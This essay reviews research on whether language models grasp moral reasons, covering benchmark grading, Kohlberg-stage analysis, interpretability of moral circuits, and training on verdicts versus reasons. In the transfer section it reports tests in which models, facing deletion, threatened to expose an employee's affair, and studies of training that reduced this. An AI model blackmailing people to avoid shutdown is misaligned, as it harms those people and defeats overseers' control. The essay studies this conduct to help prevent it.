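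The first experiment used 12 published scenarios and 590 assessors. Four of the six models did better than people at identifying relevant features, and no model did reliably worse than people at any of the five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details and the wording gave fewer moral cues. Its 586 assessors judged three of the models worse than people at identifying relevant features and the other three about the same. The study estimated statistically that an assessor would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of relevant features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

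The drop is what Graff would expect, and a similar drop in a nurse would be worrying. But the human answers were better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than other people. Either spotting what matters takes no special training, or the assessors couldn't tell an excellent answer from an ordinary one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

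Zhu and Lazar (Lazar worked on both studies) challenge a different set of low scores, from MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, free-form answers by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 68% to 72% of the available credit. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists instead, as the philosophers had, the models' checklists captured 84% to 89% of what was in the human ones. They also found that 44% of the human checklists broke MoReBench's rule about how general each point should be. Rewriting those checklists to fit the rule raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

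Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the grading. However, the checklist task may be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the human points in a checklist but scored only 54% when it answered freely. A long list has many chances to match, and Zhu and Lazar treat the checklist as a measure of what a model knows, not of how well it can organise that knowledge into an answer. A nurse might list heavy bedding if asked what could hurt a patient with damaged nerves, and still pull a heavy blanket over the patient that evening. MoReBench also presents its cases as dilemmas, so high scores on it don't show that a model would notice a moral consideration among irrelevant details.

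### The reasons models give

B.W., the boy with the malformed frontal region, might have learned to say that punching causes pain without caring about the pain. This worry is stronger for language models, because developers train them to produce plausible text. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues compared the reasons that 13 models gave with the choices they made. The researchers collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, such as the trolley problem and the case of a man who could steal a drug for his wife. Other models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract principles.

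The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Only about 1% fell into the bottom two stages, so the models hardly ever cited punishment or self-interest, unlike the two patients in Iowa with early brain injuries. But we can't infer much from this, since raters would probably not reward a model for saying that it avoids cruelty to avoid losing marks. For most models, the stage of the reasons matched the choice fairly well. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling".

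A mismatch between a model's moral reasoning and its choices would be good evidence that the reasoning is a facsimile if the measure were sound, but Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at any stage may choose either option. In the Heinz dilemma, someone could refuse to steal the drug for fear of prison or out of respect for the chemist's rights, so a model that refuses and mentions rights isn't necessarily inconsistent. The models also made these choices about stories, in the same answer as their reasons. A model's choices might differ more from its principles if it were taking real actions.

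*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested what motives language models attribute to people. In its scenario, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the physician's character across these four cases much as two groups of people did, with correlations between .90 and .95 for the first group. But the models attributed different motives to him than people did. People rated him no more eager to help others when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, and somewhat more eager to harm a colleague. All five models rated him more eager to help when he reported it, by between 0.65 and 3.5 points on a six-point scale, and none raised its ratings of hostile motives as much as people did.

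A model can therefore agree with people about who behaved well while disagreeing about what was going on. This is a problem for psychologists who want to use models in place of human participants, but it is weaker evidence that models miss moral reasons, because the people may have been too cynical about the physician. A smaller result is more troubling because it shows that high average agreement can hide a failure to respond to what the experimenters changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated the physician's character almost identically whether he kept quiet or went to the newspaper, yet its ratings across the four cases still correlated at .92 with people's.

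Researchers can also study a model's internal workings in far more detail than B.W.'s. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines what the components that change a model's moral answers are sensitive to. The researchers studied 14 fairly small models, using pairs of phrases that differed by a few words, such as one about comforting a crying child and another about mocking him. They copied a component's output for one phrase into the model's processing of the other and measured how much the answer changed. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, to test whether the same components handled those differences too.

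The components that changed moral answers accounted for the same share of the effect on the other kinds of judgement when the phrase ended with "is morally", and nearly the same share when it ended with "is". These components also mattered for ordinary moral scenarios that the researchers hadn't written. Removing ten of them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, whereas removing ten random components eliminated 1% to 3%. Another kind of internal pattern, which researchers might easily have labelled "moral", responded mostly to the word "morally".

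A model can judge a theft and a rude remark with the same components without treating theft as bad manners. Sackris thinks people also use one general capacity for every kind of judgement. The models could usually identify which standard was at stake, and suppressing that information slightly weakened the moral verdicts of seven of the eight models tested. The models also often rated a harm to someone else as worse than the same harm to the person acting, which would be odd if they judged everything by prudence. But the finding about the word "morally" shows how easily researchers could mistake a reaction to vocabulary for a reaction to harm.

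### Transfer: training on verdicts and training on reasons

If correction taught a model why certain acts are wrong, and not only to avoid them, the lesson should carry over to situations unlike those in training. The closest test of this comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers had found that models sometimes behaved badly in fictional emergencies. In one, a model that manages email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. They typically explained that this might count as blackmail but that their assigned goal came first. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, such a model recognised a reason against the act but gave it too little weight or failed to act on it.

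Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of such tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss ethics and its own values as it held back. The assistant acted rightly in both sets, but training on the second reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

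In a third set of examples, less like the tests, a person asked for advice about an ethical problem and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. This set was far smaller, but training on it reduced misbehaviour at least as much, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. When the researchers left out a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the tests.

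We would expect these results if training on actions produced something like conditioned avoidance and training on reasons produced something broader. A boy who has only learned not to hit his sister may pinch her instead, and Sonnet 4.5's record looks a little like that. The results are also evidence that feedback can teach a model more than a list of forbidden acts, since giving advice about a copyright dispute has almost nothing in common with blackmailing Kyle.

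But Anthropic was testing its own models, and the comparison didn't isolate the effect of adding reasons. Some of the extra instructions told the assistant to be open about what it was doing, to defer to people or to respect established norms, so the model may have learned deference more than ethics. The reasons in the examples were also written out in the answer, and for a model that has learned to discuss ethics before acting, the discussion itself may improve its behaviour. That could still be a real response to moral reasons, since people also talk themselves into behaving better. A sample of the trained model's reasoning includes an objection to violating Kyle's privacy, but also an argument that an AI system willing to blackmail people deserves to be shut down. The second reason could be about what happens to systems like itself rather than about Kyle, and the test can't show which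 reason made the difference.

Rewarding a model for its arguments doesn't always help it respond to moral reasons. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical viewpoint, compared them with each other, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. On a separate set of hard cases, reversing the order of the options changed the trained model's verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. It also used "must" and "should" more often and hedged less.

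The model's judgement didn't improve. When a conflict was told from each side in turn, the model sided with both narrators in about 44% of cases, almost as often as before. It accepted users' misleading framings slightly more often, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The most likely explanation is that the reward tracked how good an argument sounded. Anthropic's examples came with principles that someone had thought about, whereas only the model itself judged its arguments here. Training on reasons seems to need some check on whether the reasons are good, just as the nurse's seniors had to send her back to the patient.

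A cleaner experiment would show three groups of models the same situations and the same right actions. One group would also see the real reason for each action, another would see an irrelevant explanation of the same length, and the third would see no explanation. The experimenters could then compare the groups in situations with new kinds of harm. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) offers a useful method for this comparison, which is to train models on one value at a time and measure how their adherence to many other values changes.

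### Defeaters and authority

Anthropic's blackmail tests measure how often a model does something wrong, so a model that never revealed anyone's secrets would get a perfect score. To test for defeaters, experimenters would need to add cases in which revealing a secret is right, such as when the employee is drunk and about to drive the company's delivery van. A model that understood what was wrong with exposing Kyle's affair should reveal that the employee is drunk, but one that had learned only to keep quiet about employees' private lives would not. None of the training studies above includes pairs of cases like this, though Haas and colleagues' surprise party example shows how to write them.

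Several studies show models changing their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar name led the model to fall back on what it had learned from fiction about how AI systems behave. Gemma tends to side with whoever describes a quarrel, even though the facts of the quarrel don't depend on who describes it.

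None of the studies discussed here directly asked a model whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it. The closest is *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, in which people compared a model's comments on transgressions with comments written by humans. Half the transgressions harmed someone and half broke a convention. People rated the model's comments as better, especially for the harmful acts. But a good explanation of why an act is wrong doesn't show whether the model's judgment would change with an authority's permission.

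Asking a model the questions in the moral/conventional test wouldn't tell us much, because textbooks describe the test and its usual results. A better test would give the model a task and have its supervisor authorise something cruel along the way. This matters more for language models than for children, since developers deliberately train models to accept human decisions. In Anthropic's sample of improved reasoning, the model accepts being wiped partly because the company's leaders approved it. The developers may want that, but a model could also learn from it that approval makes anything acceptable.

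Two other tests are also harder to apply to language models than to people. One is to remove the punishment and see whether the behaviour continues. A model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so a habit can't fade for lack of reward, just as the boy's reluctance couldn't fade if he never hit his sister again. Experimenters could instead tell a model that nobody will score or read its answers, as they might tell the nurse that nobody will ever find out, but the model might not believe them. The other test is whether the learner criticises the teacher. To generate training examples, Anthropic's researchers gave the assistant instructions that included arguing loudly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to people. If a model trained on such examples objects to one of Anthropic's rules, it may do so because of that training, as a nurse may speak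 up because managers praise staff who do.
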